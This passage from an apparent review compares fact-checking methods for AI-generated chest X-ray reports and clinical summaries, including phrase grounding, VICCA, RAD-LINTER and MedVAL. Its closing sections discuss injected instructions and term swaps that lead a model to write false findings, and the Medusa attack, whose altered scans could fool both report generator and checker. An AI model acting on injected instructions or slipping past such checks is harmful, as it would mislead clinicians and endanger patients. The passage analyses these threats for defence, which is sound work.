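One way around this is to check statements against a part of the record that the edit is unlikely to reach. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) compares each statement in a summary with the structured data in the patient's record, and a clinician then reviews the labels. Experts judged 97 of 104 summaries to be clinically consistent, but this measures the quality of the summaries more than the check's ability to find errors. Changing a word in a note would not alter the structured data, but those data may not include details such as the side of an effusion.

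### Judging each finding against the X-ray

*Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check a report against the image. Software first reduces each sentence to a structured finding. "Moderate pulmonary edema on the right" becomes three entries: present, pulmonary edema, right lung. The word "moderate" is lost in this example. Because the vocabulary is standard, differently worded reports can produce the same entries.

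A second model receives the image and the finding. It judges whether the finding is real and draws a box around the place where it should be. The researchers trained it on findings from real reports and on three kinds of altered finding:

- **Reversed:** "edema" becomes "no edema".
- **Moved:** the finding stays the same, but its location changes.
- **Substituted:** a different finding takes its place.

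These closely resemble the meaning-changing edits in the term-swap experiment. The researchers produced about 27 million of them, compared with 1.6 million real findings.

The table gives results on four public collections. Overlap is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Collection | Findings judged correctly | Altered findings in the collection | Overlap |
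|---|---|---|---|
| Chest ImaGenome | 92% | 85% | 0.54 |
| MS-CXR | 94% | 92% | 0.53 |
| ChestX-ray8 | 92% | 87% | 0.57 |
| VinDr-CXR | 90% | 73% | 0.49 |

The third column helps in judging the trained model's accuracy. If the test images had the same mix of real and altered findings as the whole collection, a model that called every finding false would have been right 92% of the time on MS-CXR. The trained model would have been much more accurate than that rule only on VinDr-CXR. Separate error rates for real and altered findings would show how good the trained model is.

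The researchers then used the model to score reports from seven generators, including MAIRA-2 and XrayGPT. The error score combines the share of findings that the model rejects with how poorly their locations match. They calculated it once from the model's predictions and once from the verified findings. For XrayGPT on Chest ImaGenome, the two scores were 0.622 and 0.626. Across all generators and collections, the concordance between the two scores was 0.997, where 1 means identical scores. An earlier classifier that judged whole sentences reached 0.831.

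This near-perfect figure is based on averages over each collection's images, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Large differences between collections also raise it. Reports on MS-CXR and ChestX-ray8 had error scores of 0.30 to 0.47 by either method, while reports on the other two had scores of 0.54 to 0.74. The result is good evidence that a developer could use the model to compare report generators without reference reports, but much weaker evidence that the model would catch a particular false finding in one patient's report.

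The method looks promising for detecting a swapped side, because a box in the left lung would not overlap a location in the right lung. A wrong zone within the same lung is harder to detect when even correct predictions overlap the true location by only about half. Mahmood and colleagues excluded severity errors from the training and plan to address omitted findings in future work.

### Generating an X-ray from the report

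*VICCA* (Gholipour Picha, Al Chanti and Caplier, 2025) uses a more indirect method that produces two scores. One model finds the region of the X-ray that a phrase in the report describes and gives a confidence score. An image generator then makes a new X-ray from the same phrase and an outline of the patient's lungs. The second score measures how similar the region looks in the two images, which should be high if the report is accurate.

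In one case, the correct phrase "Cardiomegaly with mild pulmonary vascular congestion" had a confidence score of 76%, while the false phrase "Left-sided Pulmonary Edema" had a score of 20%.

The larger test compared real reports with random reports that described other diseases, for 1,901 samples:

| Outcome | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The real report did better | 1,063 | 56% |
| The random report did better | 431 | 23% |
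| Neither could be located well enough | 407 | 21% |

The method preferred a report about the wrong disease in nearly a quarter of cases. The researchers attribute some of these errors to diseases that look alike on an X-ray, such as a nodule and a lung opacity. Telling "left" from "right" in an otherwise accurate report should be even harder.

They also report that the scores found every positive case and wrongly accepted about 31% of negative ones. These rates are weak evidence of how well the scores detect false reports, because a case counted as positive if the first model located a region in both the original and the generated image, whether or not the report was correct.

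The generator may also hide some errors. One patient's right lung was completely white on the X-ray. The generated image showed the same white lung even with a random report that did not mention it, perhaps because the outline of the lungs revealed it. A report that omitted this finding could therefore produce an image similar to the X-ray, and the omission could be missed. However, a classifier found the expected diseases in VICCA's generated images with an average accuracy of 88.5%, so they seem to contain more diagnostic information than the images Rafferty and colleagues made from edited reports.

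### Comparing a report with classifier scores

An image check may seem to work even if it ignores the image. Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) found this in an early version of their test for *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*. A model that read only the text scored well on reports with inserted errors, presumably because the altered text contained clues.

Their system, RAD-LINTER, gives a small language model the report and nine scores from an image classifier, one for each of nine findings. A high score means that the classifier sees strong signs of that finding. To force the model to use both, they left the reports unaltered and combined them with scores from other patients in groups of four:

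| Report | High score for atelectasis | Low score for atelectasis |
|---|---|---|
| "No atelectasis" | Conflict | Agreement |
| "Atelectasis is present" | Agreement | Conflict |

Atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung. Each report and each set of scores appears in one conflicting pair and one agreeing pair, so a system that uses only the reports or only the scores is right exactly half the time.

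RAD-LINTER, a language model, judged 98.5% of 524 pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a program that looked for keywords and negations. On a second set, which included reports on which the researchers' automatic labellers disagreed, RAD-LINTER scored 93.4% and the program 75.3%. Both did well when the report omitted or denied a high-scoring finding. RAD-LINTER's advantage came from the other cases, such as hedged findings. Without special training, the same model scored 52.7%, barely above guessing.

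These figures measure agreement with the classifier, so if the classifier is wrong, an answer scored as correct is a false alarm about the report. Three quarters of the groups in the main set concerned an enlarged heart or atelectasis, and none concerned pneumothorax. The nine scores appear to carry no information about side or severity, so RAD-LINTER could not detect a change from "left" to "right".

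### Comparing an output with its source text

Often the only evidence at hand is the text that the model summarised. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, a paper that *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2026, trained models to grade an output against that text. Their method, MedVAL, uses four grades:

| Grade | Risk | What should happen |
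|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No expert review needed |
| 2 | Low | Expert review optional |
| 3 | Moderate | Expert review required |
| 4 | High | Expert must rewrite the text |

Physicians' labels are expensive, so the researchers had GPT-4o make the training examples. For each input, it wrote one normal output and one with a chosen amount of error, δ, which was 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1 for the four grades. GPT-4o then graded both outputs on the same scale. If c is its grade for the normal output and p its grade for the faulty one, the example's consistency is

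M = 1 − [c² + (p − δ)² + (p − c − δ)²] / 6

The researchers kept examples with M of at least 0.9. Suppose GPT-4o was meant to write a high-risk error (δ = 1) and graded the normal output 0. Grading the faulty output 0.67 gives an M of 0.96, so the example is kept, while grading it 0.33 gives 0.85, so the example is dropped. The filter therefore allows a disagreement of one grade. It kept 1,131 of 2,000 examples, and models trained on these did better than models trained on all 2,000.

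For the test, 12 physicians graded 840 outputs from six tasks, released as *MedVAL-Bench* (2026). The tasks included writing an impression from the findings and simplifying an impression for the patient. A language model wrote the outputs with prompts that asked for a random level of error, so the set contains many more mistakes than ordinary use would produce. On 90 outputs that several physicians graded, their agreement was high (0.85, where 1 is perfect).

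MedVAL training raised the average F1 score for choosing the exact grade from 0.37 to 0.51. The score of the best model, GPT-4o, rose from 0.55 to 0.59. A simpler task is to decide whether an output is unsafe, meaning grade 3 or 4. Each table cell gives the result before and after training.

| Model | Unsafe outputs caught | Safe outputs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 9%, 92% | 96%, 56% |
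| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 67%, 79% | 65%, 79% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 86%, 84% | 64%, 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78%, 85% | 81%, 83% |
| GPT-4o | 84%, 79% | 86%, 91% |

The smallest Llama model gained the most because it had caught almost nothing beforehand. It accounts for much of the rise in the average F1 score on this question, which went from 0.66 to 0.83 with it and from 0.79 to 0.83 without it. GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the unsafe outputs, about one in five. Aali and colleagues report that GPT-4o did no worse than a single physician, but that result comes from the same 90 outputs.

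More than half of the test outputs were unsafe. If only 5% were, as might happen in ordinary use, about 15% of the trained Qwen3 model's flags would be correct, according to the false-alarm formula in the previous section.

MedVAL is still far better than word overlap for checking generated statements. On 190 generated impressions, the trained GPT-4o's grades had a correlation of 0.83 with the physicians' grades, compared with 0.26 for ROUGE-L and 0.14 for BERTScore. In one case, the findings described no sign of pneumonia, but the generated impression included "Suggestive of pneumonia." The untrained GPT-4o rated the risk as low. After training, it identified the contradiction and a second error, calcium deposits placed in the wrong blood vessel.

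### Which check catches which edit

None of these researchers tested whether their check detects a changed word in a source document or patient's record, or an X-ray altered the way an attacker would alter it. Aali and colleagues had a model write faulty outputs for correct inputs, Mahmood and colleagues altered the findings that their model had to judge, and Gholipour Picha and colleagues exchanged whole reports. Cheng, Wen and Lu came closest by swapping the evidence itself, but their test rewarded the checker for following whatever scores it received. Chung and colleagues altered nothing. The table is therefore inferred from how each method works.

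| What goes wrong | Check against the source text | Check against the notes | Check against the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typo or injected instruction makes the model write a false finding | Should catch it | Should catch it if the notes cover the point | Should catch it if the finding would be visible |
| "Left" becomes "right" in the source report, and the output follows | Misses it | Catches it only if other notes name the side | The method by Mahmood and colleagues should catch it |
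| "Mild" becomes "severe" in the source report, and the output follows | Misses it | Catches it only if other notes give the severity | Probably misses it |
| Someone deletes a finding from the source report | Misses it | Misses it | Only RAD-LINTER looks for missing findings |
| A note contains an unsupported diagnosis | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it only if the disease would show on the scan |
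| An attacker alters the scan | Does not apply | Catches it only if the notes conflict with the output | Probably misses it |

Checking a summary against its source text can also lead a clinician to undo a correction. Suppose the impression wrongly places an effusion on the right, and a model with access to the scan correctly writes "left" in the patient's summary. The check would flag "left", and a clinician who trusted the flag would change it to "right".

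The last row needs particular caution because the image checks use neural networks to read the scan, much like the models whose reports they check. The check by Mahmood and colleagues builds on CLIP, a widely used type of image encoder, and the *Medusa* attack fooled retrievers of that type with altered X-rays prepared on other models. An altered scan might therefore mislead the report generator and the checker in the same way, so that the two agree. The notes offer more independent evidence here, if someone has already examined or scanned the patient.

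For edits to text, an image check is most useful on the radiologist's report, before any other model reads it. If the check finds that the report names the wrong side of the body, the error never enters the record that a later notes-based check would use as ground truth.
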